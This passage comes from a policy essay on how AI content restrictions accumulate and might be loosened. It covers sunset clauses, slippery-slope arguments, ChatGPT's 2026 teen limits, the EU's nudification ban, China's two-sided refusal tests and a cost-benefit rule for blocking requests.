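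The clause should also state exactly what ends and when. Molloy and colleagues criticise the Canadian anti-terrorism law for setting its deadline at the end of the fifteenth day on which parliament sat after December 31, 2006. Few people outside parliament could have worked out that date. A calendar date gives opponents and supporters the same chance to prepare.

The review should come late enough for the rule to have had an effect but early enough to inform the vote. A year is enough for some laws, but the assault weapons ban apparently needed more than ten. The reviewer should be independent of the agency that runs the programme, since few agencies will conclude that their own work is unnecessary. Britain, for instance, requires an independent person to report on one of its main anti-terrorism laws, and the government must give that report to parliament.

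What the reviewer has to measure also matters. Wegrich and colleagues found that reviewers usually check only whether a rule achieves its own goals. A rule that slightly reduces accidents will pass that test even if it costs far more than it saves. They recommend including the costs to those who must obey the rule, which would give its opponents evidence for the renewal debate. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, compare the actual costs and benefits of major rules with what the agencies predicted. Manns suggests starting with a pilot study and reviewing only economically significant rules, which would avoid much of the workload that the SUNSET rule would have created.

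Lawmakers can also write the test into the clause. In a conditional sunset, a law might expire after five years unless an evaluation finds that it has reduced overdose deaths. The clause has to specify what happens if the evaluation is late or inconclusive. If the law lapses in that case, its supporters have a reason to pay for good research, but a useful law may end because its effects are hard to measure. If the law stays in force, its supporters may not want a conclusive evaluation, because it could end the law.

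Deadlines should be spread out so that reviewers can keep up. Australia makes most government regulations expire after ten years unless the government exempts them or postpones the date. A review found that the system worked well overall but recommended some corrections. Exemptions can protect rules that people need to rely on for longer, such as those governing pensions, but if agencies can freely exempt their own rules, the deadline loses its effect.

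For the same reason, whoever benefits from a rule should not be able to extend it alone and unnoticed. A legislature at least has to vote in public to extend a law, but an AI company could change the expiry date on one of its own restrictions without telling anyone.

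## Slippery slopes: whether one restriction leads to the next

Restrictions could accumulate through a slippery slope as well as through a ratchet driven by incidents and blame. On a slippery slope, adopting one restriction makes people more likely to adopt the next, even without another incident. OpenAI's limits for teenagers on ChatGPT, which grew in several steps during 2026, are a useful test of whether this happens.

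### When the argument is sound

In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer describes a slippery slope argument as a warning that a tolerable step (the "instant case") will lead to an intolerable one (the "danger case"). The person making the argument may not object to the first step itself. This differs from objecting that a rule is too broad. A ban on "dangerous information" would cover questions about household bleach from the day it took effect, so critics could object to it without predicting any further restrictions.

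Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, gives a broader definition. A slope exists whenever decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. You should then reject A if

(chance of B with A − chance of B without A) × harm of B > benefit of A

Suppose that using age detection to apply a few limits to teenagers would be worth $10 million to the public, while much wider limits would cause a net harm of $100 million. If the first step raises the chance of the wider limits from 30% to 35%, it adds an expected loss of $5 million and is still worth taking. Only the increase of five percentage points counts against the first step, because the 30% risk exists without it. An opponent who counts the full 35% would overstate the expected loss as $35 million.

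Nobody can estimate the rise from 30% to 35% without some idea of how the first step would cause the second, so a sound slippery-slope argument has to include a mechanism.

### How one step can lead to another

The simplest mechanism is that one step makes the next easier to carry out. If a government doesn't know who owns guns, confiscating them means searching every home. Once owners have registered their guns, it can search only the homes of those who don't hand them over. Confiscation of some types of gun followed registration in England, Australia and New York City, though Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. Britain and Australia acted after mass shootings in 1996, so the shootings may have prompted the confiscations, and registration may have made them easier to carry out. In another example, the US government introduced Social Security numbers with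 an assurance that they wouldn't serve as national identity numbers, but once the system existed, it was tempting to use them for many other purposes.

A restriction can also change attitudes. People who know little about a drug may reasonably infer from a ban that it is dangerous, and then support stricter enforcement. In one survey that Volokh cites, support for racial preferences in federal contracts rose from 43% to 57% when interviewers mentioned that Congress had already enacted them. He expects this effect to be strongest where the subject seems complicated, people have no firm opinions and they trust whoever made the rule. Users who see a chatbot refuse to discuss a subject may similarly infer that the subject is dangerous.

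Small changes may get through because few people have time to resist them. Reporters prefer a new story to another step in an old one, and opponents who fight every detail risk looking like extremists. In 1991, the mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault weapons, said openly that gun control had to come one step at a time.

Political momentum arises because legislators don't know exactly how powerful a lobby is. When it loses one vote, they may become less afraid of voting against it again. In May 1991, the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill on handgun sales, and one of the bill's supporters said the National Rifle Association's stranglehold on Congress was broken. That October, however, the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 types of gun to a crime bill.

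Congress banned some assault weapons in 1994. According to *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the columnist Charles Krauthammer wanted to disarm the public altogether and thought such a ban would do little to reduce crime but would get people used to the idea of confiscation. Congress let the ban expire after ten years, and no national ban on handguns followed. Supporters and opponents of a first restriction can both overestimate what it will lead to.

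### A vote that slides

Volokh shows that a slope can exist even if nobody changes their mind about what is right. His example concerns street cameras, which voters first accept without face recognition and then upgrade because the cameras are already there. The same can happen with age detection. Suppose a legislature has three options:

- 0: no age detection
- A: age detection, used for a few teen limits
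- B: wide limits built on age detection.

The voters fall into three groups, whose preferences run from best to worst.

| Share of voters | Before anyone builds age detection | After it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | B, A, 0 | B, A, 0 |
| 30% | A, 0, B | A, 0, B |
| 40% | 0, B, A | B, A, 0 |

The largest group objects to the cost of age detection. Suppose each member values a few limits (A) at $3 and wide limits (B) at $10, but building age detection would cost each of them $15. Before it is built, A would leave each member $12 worse off and B $5 worse off, so they prefer to do nothing. Once it is built, the $15 is spent whatever they choose, so they prefer B, which is worth $10 to each of them, to A, which is worth $3.

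If the legislature first voted on wide limits (B) against no limits (0), B would lose by 70% to 30%. But if it first votes on a few limits (A), A beats 0 by 60% to 40%, because the people who want wide limits prefer A to no limits. B then beats A by 70% to 30%. The legislature has adopted a policy it would have rejected at the start, and the 30% who wanted only a few limits get the option they like least. If just over a third of them had foreseen this and voted against A, it would have failed.

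The slope occurs only if the cost of building the system can't be recovered. If most of the $15 were a yearly running cost, the largest group would still prefer no age detection, and it could join the supporters of A to scrap the system by 70% to 30%. A legislature that fears a slope can therefore make B expensive, for instance by buying cameras that don't work with face recognition software.

Lower costs also affect the rules AI companies set, even though companies don't put those rules to a general vote. A company might decide that limiting teenagers' access to weapons information isn't worth the cost of building an age predictor, then add those limits at little extra cost once it has built one for another reason.

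### Vague boundaries

Schauer thought a slippery slope requires either imprecise language or people who can't fully grasp the distinction they are supposed to apply. Volokh disagrees, and the vote above supports him, since every voter understands the difference between A and B. But vague language can still make a slide from A to B more likely.

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) describes a slippery slope as a chain of arguments in which accepting one makes people more likely to accept the next, without logically committing them to it. Suppose a company blocks "practical information about weapons" for teenagers. A question about removing a serial number from a pistol clearly falls under the rule. If the company then decides that cleaning a rifle counts too, it may have a harder time explaining why loading a musket in a museum doesn't.

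In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) tested how such boundaries move. They told psychology students that Finland protects areas with unusually many species of large animals. Areas with 114 and 149 species had not qualified, while areas with 224 and 259 had. Some students read about another protected area with 194 species, and others about one with 218. The students then judged an area with 179 species. Eleven of the 15 students who had read about the 194-species area thought the new area should qualify, compared with none of the 15 who had read about the 218-species area.

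Two other groups of 15 instead read a slippery-slope argument, which warned that protecting the area with 194 or 218 species would lead to protecting the one with 179. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the argument's strength at an average of 4 for the area with 194 species and 2.6 for the one with 218. They found the argument more convincing when the boundary was more likely to move, but even then the average rating was below the middle of the scale.

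In another experiment, Corner and colleagues gave 60 students slope arguments on subjects such as euthanasia and identity cards. The students found an argument stronger when the feared outcome was worse and when the text described a plausible way it could come about. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011), by the same three researchers, confirmed that people find slope arguments stronger when the first step resembles the last.

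These experiments show that people judge slippery slope arguments by sensible criteria, and that one decision can influence the next. They don't show how often one real rule leads to another, because students reading about imaginary animals don't face the budgets, lobbyists and critics that real rule-makers do. Corner and colleagues also measure an argument's strength by how likely the second step is once the first has happened, which leaves out how likely the second step would have been anyway.

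The effect may be more direct in AI systems than in people, because a classifier trained to block more borderline requests may also start blocking similar but harmless ones. Developers can prevent some of this by adding examples of requests to allow, as Anthropic did for biology.

### ChatGPT's teen limits in 2026

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. On August 18, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, for users aged 13 to 17, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* explains that it is a mode, not a separate app, and switches on when a user is known or suspected to be a teenager. The mode added study tools, parental controls, more content safeguards and limits on how much the chatbot may act like a human.

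On October 30, OpenAI announced further limits, to begin within weeks. Its rules already forbade helping anyone plan violence and limited help that could let teenagers find or obtain weapons, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). The new limits went further for teenagers and also affected adults:

| Change | Who it applies to | Does it need age prediction? |
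|---|---|---|
| Less practical detail about weapons and security systems, even for harmless questions | Teenagers | Yes, for those who haven't given their true age |
| Less detail about past mass attacks and attackers | Everyone | No |
| Ending chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and pausing accounts after several such chats | Everyone | No |

The weapons limits best fit the mechanism in which one restriction makes the next easier to add. ChatGPT was already due to answer more cautiously when recent chats contained warning signs of violence. OpenAI said it was working to apply those stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Once it had an age predictor and a set of stricter answers, OpenAI would mostly need to connect the two.

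The weapons limits also fit the idea of a moving boundary. OpenAI first limited help with getting weapons, then limited practical information about weapons and about security systems, which aren't weapons. But a burglar or a school attacker could use either kind of information, so OpenAI may have been applying the same principle about harm throughout.

Age prediction can't explain ChatGPT's limits on discussing past attacks. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", as quoted in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), so OpenAI could have introduced them even if it had never tried to predict users' ages. ChatGPT will still discuss how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs, but it won't reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did.

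Age prediction may even have kept the weapons limits narrower. A company that is worried about teenagers but can't identify them has to restrict either everyone or only those who admit their age. If OpenAI would otherwise have restricted everyone, most adults avoided the new limits because of age prediction.

Adults whom the age predictor mistakes for minors will still face each new teen limit until they prove their age. OpenAI now keeps checking for new age signals as people use ChatGPT, so it could correctly classify someone as an adult in August and move them into the teen mode in November.

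The other mechanisms have less support. Nothing suggests that ChatGPT for Teens changed how the public or OpenAI's staff view questions about weapons. Reporters were still interested in October, when the announcement drew several reports, including Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), a Reuters story. Inattention therefore doesn't explain how the limits got through, although users may object less to each small step than they would to all of them at once.

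Momentum is more plausible, because critics who see that pressure works have a reason to ask for more. OpenAI had already revised its rules for under-18s in December 2025, amid growing pressure over teenagers' use of chatbots (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). In August, Torney and Radesky, writing for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, called separate protections for minors the right direction but wanted evidence that they worked. On October 7, the institute rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk", and OpenAI announced the new limits 23 days later.

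One of the institute's main complaints was that parents got no alerts when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI disputed the findings and told the Associated Press that much of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active. The October announcement focused on violence rather than on those alerts, which suggests it was not a concession to the institute.

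### Slope or separate responses?

When one restriction follows another, both may have the same cause. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, denied in 1993 that limiting teenagers' access to cigarette machines would lead to a total ban on smoking in public places, but the official's commission later imposed that ban. This doesn't prove that the first rule caused the second. Evidence about second-hand smoke was growing, and many towns banned smoking without first restricting cigarette machines.

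OpenAI's internal records would be the best evidence of whether one ChatGPT restriction led to the next. A slippery slope would be likely if OpenAI had rejected the weapons limits in 2025 as too expensive, then approved them because the age predictor existed. The limits would look more like a separate response if the records showed staff discussing a particular attack or a rise in violent chats, and if OpenAI would have found another way to act without the predictor.

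Outsiders could compare rival companies to see whether one restriction leads to another. If companies with age prediction limit weapons information for teenagers and similar companies without it don't, age prediction probably contributed to the limits. If all of them tighten their rules in the same few months, they are probably responding to the same events or pressure. Volokh wanted to include case studies of slippery slopes in his article but left them out because it is so hard to tell whether a later law would have passed without the earlier one.

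OpenAI had a separate reason to act on violence. It says it referred more than 200 cases to the police between July and September 2026. It hasn't published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many involved teenagers or whether the number was rising. Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and may help answer these questions. On current evidence, OpenAI probably added the teen weapons limits partly because earlier restrictions had made them easier to add, while the limits for everyone look more like a response to a separate harm.

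OpenAI's next step, on November 16, was to release a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with measures that interrupt harmful behaviour, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. A company would have an obvious reason to take this step too, whether or not it had limited what teenagers can learn about weapons.

### Objections and replies

A person deciding whether to accept A needs to know only how likely it is to lead to B, just as people buy insurance against losses that may never happen. Textbooks often class the slippery slope as a fallacy because A doesn't logically require B, which is a good objection only to the claim that B is certain. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, argues that a prediction of this kind is an ordinary argument from consequences and doesn't deserve a separate name, which may be right but doesn't change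 the risk.

Critics also ask why people who can stop at A today couldn't stop there tomorrow. Volokh answers that different people may be deciding by then. In the voting example, the 30% who support A decide the first vote but are outvoted in the second. At a company, the managers who promise that a tool will have only one use may have left by the time someone suggests another.

Another objection is that slippery-slope arguments would rule out too much. Creating a police force could lead to a police state, yet nearly everyone accepts the risk. Requiring a mechanism and a rough probability removes many of the implausible arguments, but people don't always apply that test. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) studied who is most prone to slippery-slope thinking. In its analysis of more than 57,000 comments from political forums on Reddit, comments that used slippery-slope reasoning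 tended to get more approval from other users, according to PsyPost's *Conservatives are more prone to slippery slope thinking*. An argument's popularity is therefore poor evidence that the slope exists.

Schauer also pointed out that the opposing side can often describe a slope of its own. Refusing to restrict weapons information might lead to an attack, public anger and a much harsher law. Anyone who warns about one slope should consider both, though they don't necessarily cancel out, because one may have a more plausible mechanism or a worse outcome.

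### Fear of the slope towards loosening

People use slippery-slope arguments to keep restrictions as well as to oppose them. Opponents of same-sex marriage in the United States warned that it would lead to legal polygamy. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* examines this argument. Same-sex marriage has been legal nationwide since 2015, but no state issues licences for polygamous marriages.

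Rules can nevertheless become more permissive. American law protects most speech but lets governments ban obscene material, so courts have to decide what is obscene. The Supreme Court once came within one vote of dropping this exception, partly because the test was so hard to apply, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*. When a middle position is hard to administer, decision-makers may abandon it for either extreme. ChatGPT's adult mode was such a middle position, and OpenAI fell back on the full ban.

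An AI company could use the same reasoning to refuse the programmer with the old server. If its model writes exploits for publicly known flaws, customers may ask for exploits for flaws that only a few people know about, and the boundary between the two is vague. But Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can loosen one restriction without loosening the next. Two months after it permitted searches for software flaws, it still didn't let the general public use its model to write exploits, though two months is a short test.

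Existing tools can also make it easier to loosen restrictions. Once Anthropic had a system for checking security professionals, it could use the same system to give them access to a more capable model. OpenAI's age predictor could likewise have made it easier to relax rules for adults. Because such tools can support either more restrictions or fewer, we can't tell from them alone which way a company will move. Fear of blame may determine the direction, which is one way a ratchet and a slippery slope could reinforce each other.

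A majority may want A and nothing more, but reject it because some of them fear it will lead to B. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. It can block a useful restriction as easily as a useful loosening. In the voting example, the supporters of A would have to give up a few sensible limits for teenagers to avoid much wider ones.

Volokh suggests ways to make the middle position safer. A constitutional right can rule out B, so that people who fear B can accept A. Legislators can also write a ban on B into the law that creates A. A later legislature could repeal the ban, but only by breaking an explicit promise. Similarly, an AI company could publish a list of what it will use age prediction for and announce any addition before it takes effect.

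Decision-makers can also pair a new restriction with the removal of an old one, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* proposes, so that neither side gains momentum. Altman offered ChatGPT's users such a bargain in autumn 2025, with stricter rules for teenagers and erotica for adults, but OpenAI delivered only the stricter rules. Such a bargain is safer if both changes take effect on the same day, or if the new restriction expires when the promised loosening doesn't come.

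## Restrictions written into law: the EU and China

How easily a legal restriction loosens depends on whether it expires, who reviews it, and whether anyone counts the harmless requests it blocks. The European Union has banned AI systems that undress people in pictures, and reviews its list of banned AI practices every year. China requires chatbots to refuse forbidden questions but also limits how many permitted questions they may refuse.

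### From the Grok images to a ban

On December 29, 2025, the social network X began letting users alter photographs of real people with the chatbot Grok, including by removing their clothes. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical limits on undressing people on January 14, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children and put the total at just over three million.

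The EU already had a law that might have applied, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission, which enforces the Act against such platforms, opened an investigation on January 26 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had filed three yearly risk reports without mentioning Grok. By early December the investigation still had no outcome, and Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed another rule or should enforce the ones it had.

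In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Without waiting for the outcome, the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudifier" systems in its amendments to that bill, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on the text on May 7, 2026. The resulting law took effect on July 27, and the ban began to apply on December 2. X had restricted its feature within 16 days, while the ban took 11 months to apply, but the ban also covers services that had restricted nothing.

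The EU tightened its rules after an incident, as the ratchet hypothesis predicts, but the incident had exposed a gap in existing law. The AI Act already banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. The Commission concluded that these bans didn't cover nudification, because nudification systems don't manipulate their victims into doing anything.

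### What the ban covers

The ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of identifiable people who haven't explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. Companies may not offer a system intended for making such material. They also may not offer a general image tool that foreseeably and repeatably produces it, unless the tool has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such material.

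The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering with classifiers. It also sets limits meant to keep the ban narrow. Companies may still develop the technical ability to make such images. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish bodies, clothing try-on tools that don't expose intimate parts, or medical images made with the patient's consent.

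However, the ban penalises companies only for doing too little to prevent abuse. A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The ban imposes no penalty if the company's filter also blocks a shop's harmless try-on pictures. The word "reasonable" limits how much a company must do to prevent abuse but not how many lawful pictures it may block, so a cautious company has good reason to block much more than the law requires.

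The requirement can also tighten without a vote, because safeguards count as adequate only if they match the state of the art. Companies therefore have to improve their filters as better ones appear. Better filters won't necessarily refuse more requests, since they may also block fewer harmless pictures.

The ban may affect dedicated nudification sites less than it affects large companies. A day after it began to apply, nine of the ten most popular sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. One day is far too soon to judge the law, but if enforcement stays weak, the ban could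 make mainstream image tools more cautious while the worst services keep operating. Grok is less likely to benefit from gaps in national enforcement, because the Commission itself enforces the AI Act for systems built into very large platforms.

### One law that tightened and loosened

The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight.

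| Provision | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nudification and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The official reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The Commission had originally wanted duties for the listed uses to begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest. Parliament preferred fixed dates because companies could plan around them.

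A postponement is weaker than a repeal because the duties will still start unless lawmakers act again. But this postponement may permanently exempt some systems, because the duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A company that launches a hiring tool in autumn 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

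The Digital Omnibus shows that EU lawmakers can loosen AI rules, but it is weak evidence that they can loosen content restrictions. The postponed duties mostly concern how companies build and supervise their systems, and the main change to what systems may produce was a new ban. This difference also fits the blame argument. The postponed duties hadn't yet protected anyone, so no one could point to a lost protection, whereas the victims of nudification were easy to identify. A simpler explanation for the postponement is that companies can't easily comply with duties when the standards for them don't exist.

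Combining the two changes may have helped both pass. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, presented the law as extending timelines while strengthening protections where possible, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The changes became law together, unlike the two halves of Altman's bargain for ChatGPT.

### A yearly review that looks for gaps

The AI Act's bans have no sunset clause, but Article 112 requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether the list of banned practices needs amending (European Commission, *Article 112*).

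The yearly review duty lasts as long as the Commission's power to adjust certain other parts of the Act. That power runs for five years from August 2024 but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. This could therefore continue indefinitely, but the bans would remain even if the reviews stopped.

The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on May 20, nearly two weeks after negotiators agreed on the nudification ban. The Act gives no criteria for revising the bans, so the Commission inferred two from the law's purpose. There must be a harmful AI practice that the existing bans don't cover, and other EU laws must not cover it either. Neither criterion can be used to identify a ban that has become unnecessary.

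The Commission can remove a use from the Act's high-risk list on its own if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. Those conditions amount to an exit criterion. Removing a ban, however, requires new EU legislation, and the Act doesn't specify what would justify it.

The evidence in the review was also better suited to finding missing bans than unnecessary ones. The Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses to a public consultation and examined 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. An incident database records harms, so it can't show the benefits of a system that a ban kept off the market. In the consultation, just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and most didn't ask for any to be removed. But the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied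 with the list, and it didn't report how many wanted a ban removed.

The review identified non-consensual nude images as a gap, using incidents from before the Grok scandal. But when the Commission asked member states in May 2025, most saw no need to change the list, mainly for the sensible reason that the bans had applied for only three months and nobody had experience enforcing them. The EU still had little such experience when it agreed to a new ban a year later, but the scandal had probably made the problem urgent.

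The missing exit criterion matters little for nudification, because it is hard to imagine sexual images made without consent becoming harmless. It matters more for bans whose justification depends on what the technology can do. For example, the Act also bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and better technology could strengthen or weaken the case for that ban. The review should cover both possibilities.

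### China's test in both directions

Unlike the EU ban, China's rules count false positives (acceptable questions that a model refuses) as well as failures to refuse. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that sets out what the assessment should test. A national standard with the same two-sided approach, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but companies that want to register have strong reasons to follow it.

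TC260-003 calls for two sets of questions about refusals:

| | Questions to refuse | Questions not to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 17 risks, including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and discrimination | China's political system, culture, history and heroes, and subjects such as gender, age and health |
| Minimum size of the set | 500 | 500 |
| Minimum random sample | 300 | 300 |
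| Required refusal rate | At least 95% | At most 5% |

As with XSTest, a model can't do well by treating every question alike. Together, the tests can also prevent a company from solving its problem by moving a classifier's cut-off score. In the earlier example of people asking for exploits, the looser setting caught too few harmful requests (90%) and the stricter one flagged too many harmless ones (15%). Any setting in between would also miss the Chinese thresholds, because catching more than 90% means flagging more than 5%, so the company would have to build a more accurate classifier.

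Under the EU ban, the same company could simply choose the stricter setting.

### Whether the cap works

The samples are large enough to catch a model that refuses too much. With 300 permitted questions, the cap allows 15 refusals, and a model that refuses 8% of such questions on average would pass only about one time in 30. The weakness is that the company builds the question sets itself. The company or an outside firm it hires also carries out the assessment, though the regulator can run its own tests before registering the service.

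A company that writes its own questions can make the cap easy to meet. Suppose a share w of the permitted questions are politically delicate, and the model refuses a share r of those but answers everything else. It passes, apart from chance, if

w × r ≤ 5%

If one question in ten is sensitive, the model can refuse half of those and still pass. The standard requires at least 20 questions on each listed subject, so a company can't leave out Chinese history altogether, but it can still ask about dynasties rather than protests.

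The Alibaba and DeepSeek models that The Future of Free Speech tested refused far more than 5% of its contentious prompts. The Chinese authorities may want models to refuse some of those prompts, so this doesn't show that the cap failed. Measuring compliance would require separating the questions that Chinese regulators permit from those they forbid, and the boundary isn't public in any detail.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Chinese officials were testing models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba with many questions. One developer told the newspaper that models had to respond during testing, but that nobody was watching once they went live. Some companies then blocked everything related to President Xi Jinping to avoid trouble. This is one person's account, but it is plausible because a forbidden answer can get a company into serious trouble at any time, while an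 unnecessary refusal after registration probably does it little harm.

The cap on refusals may still do some good, because it makes it harder for a company to have its chatbot refuse any question that mentions China's government. But a model can meet the cap by repeating the official view, and a separate test in TC260-003 requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable.

### Which design is easier to loosen

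Neither design makes a restriction expire. Chinese law generally calls for a review of standards at least every five years, after which the authorities should revise or abolish outdated ones. Chinese officials can change the list of forbidden subjects without a legislative vote, so they could loosen it faster than the EU could repeal a ban. They could also tighten it just as fast, and people in China who think a subject should be permitted have little chance to campaign openly for that change. In the EU, critics can lobby members of parliament, publish evidence and challenge enforcement decisions in court.

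The Chinese cap pushes companies to narrow filters that block permitted questions, but it gives the state no reason to shorten its list of forbidden subjects. Testing for both wrongful answers and wrongful refusals doesn't require such a list, so the EU could test compliance with its nudification ban this way without adopting any of China's political restrictions. An independent tester could send image tools requests to undress real people, mixed with requests for the clothing try-ons and medical images that the ban explicitly allows, and publish both error rates. Keeping the requests secret and repeating the test after launch would make it harder for companies to pass by choosing easy requests or by changing their filters after the first test.

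## How to test whether a restriction is still warranted

A company deciding whether to keep a filter needs to know how often the filter blocks harmless content, how often it misses harmful content, and how bad each kind of error is.

### When to block a request

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. If it is harmful, answering it does harm H on average. If it is harmless, blocking it costs the user C. The company should block the request if

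p·H > (1 − p)·C

or, rearranged,

p > C/(C + H)

In the earlier example, 10,000 people ask for exploits in a day and 100 of them mean harm. Suppose a blocked programmer loses $20 worth of time, and an exploit in the wrong hands does $2,000 of damage on average. The company should then block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful (20/2,020). The stricter classifier setting blocks 997 requests that the looser one lets through, and only seven of them (0.7%) are harmful. Blocking them would prevent $14,000 of damage but cost programmers $19,800, so the looser setting is better.

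If an exploit did $1 million of damage on average, the threshold would fall to one in 50,000. Even the stricter setting would then be too lax, because about one in 2,800 of the requests it lets through is harmful (three of 8,418). Unless the company could build a better classifier, it should block exploit requests altogether. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5 and gave a similar reason, that misuse could be catastrophic.

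H includes only the harm that the answer adds, so it is easy to overestimate. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and the answer raises an attacker's chance of success by one in 100,000. H is then $1 million. If the attacker could get the same answer from a library, H is zero and the company should answer, however alarming the request sounds. A fallback to a weaker model reduces C, but when a parent can't find out how much medicine a feverish child may take, C includes a risk to the child's health.

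### Help that nobody can take back

The rule assumes that the company decides once and learns nothing afterwards. If the company may learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value, which economists call option value. Suppose a model's help would benefit users by $10 million a year for ten years. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance it would do $60 million of harm a year, and that a one-year study would show whether it does.

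| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Release the help now, with no way back | $40 million |
| Wait a year for the study, then release if safe | $81 million |
| Release now, withdraw after a year if the study finds danger | $85 million |

An irreversible release has more expected benefit than expected harm, so it passes the simple test, but waiting does twice as well. This is a good argument for caution with open-weight models, which nobody can recall. With a closed model, the company can usually do better by loosening the restriction now and restoring it if the study goes badly.

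A researcher who helped run a large biology trial makes a similar distinction in a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For a closed model, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, because the company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. The researcher does not extend this to releases that can't be rolled back, or to cases where the stakes in the meantime are intolerably high. Restoring a filter doesn't take back answers users have already received, so if a single answer could lead to a catastrophe, the value of keeping options open is a reason for caution with closed models too.

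When nobody is trying to learn anything, the argument would justify delay year after year. In the example, waiting a year without the study reduces the expected benefit from $40 million to $36 million. The argument also leaves out irreversible losses from keeping the restriction, such as a break-in at the small firm whose owner never saw a demonstration and never paid for the upgrade. And if an equally helpful open model is already available, waiting protects little. A company that appeals to option value should therefore name the study it is waiting for and the date it expects the result.

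Restrictions can also give defenders time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can use it an "adaptation buffer". The institute expects safeguards to delay misuse rather than prevent it permanently, because building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year. A restriction with this purpose should end once defenders have prepared, or once attackers have the capability anyway.

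### What weaker models and public sources already give

The easiest way to estimate H is to find out what attackers can get elsewhere. The company gives typical requests from the blocked category to older models, rival models and people with a search engine. Experts then grade all the answers without knowing where each came from. If the restricted model's answers are no more useful than the others, the restriction prevents almost nothing. Anthropic did something like this in June 2026, when it found that even its smallest line of models could reproduce the exploit demonstration that had worried the US government.

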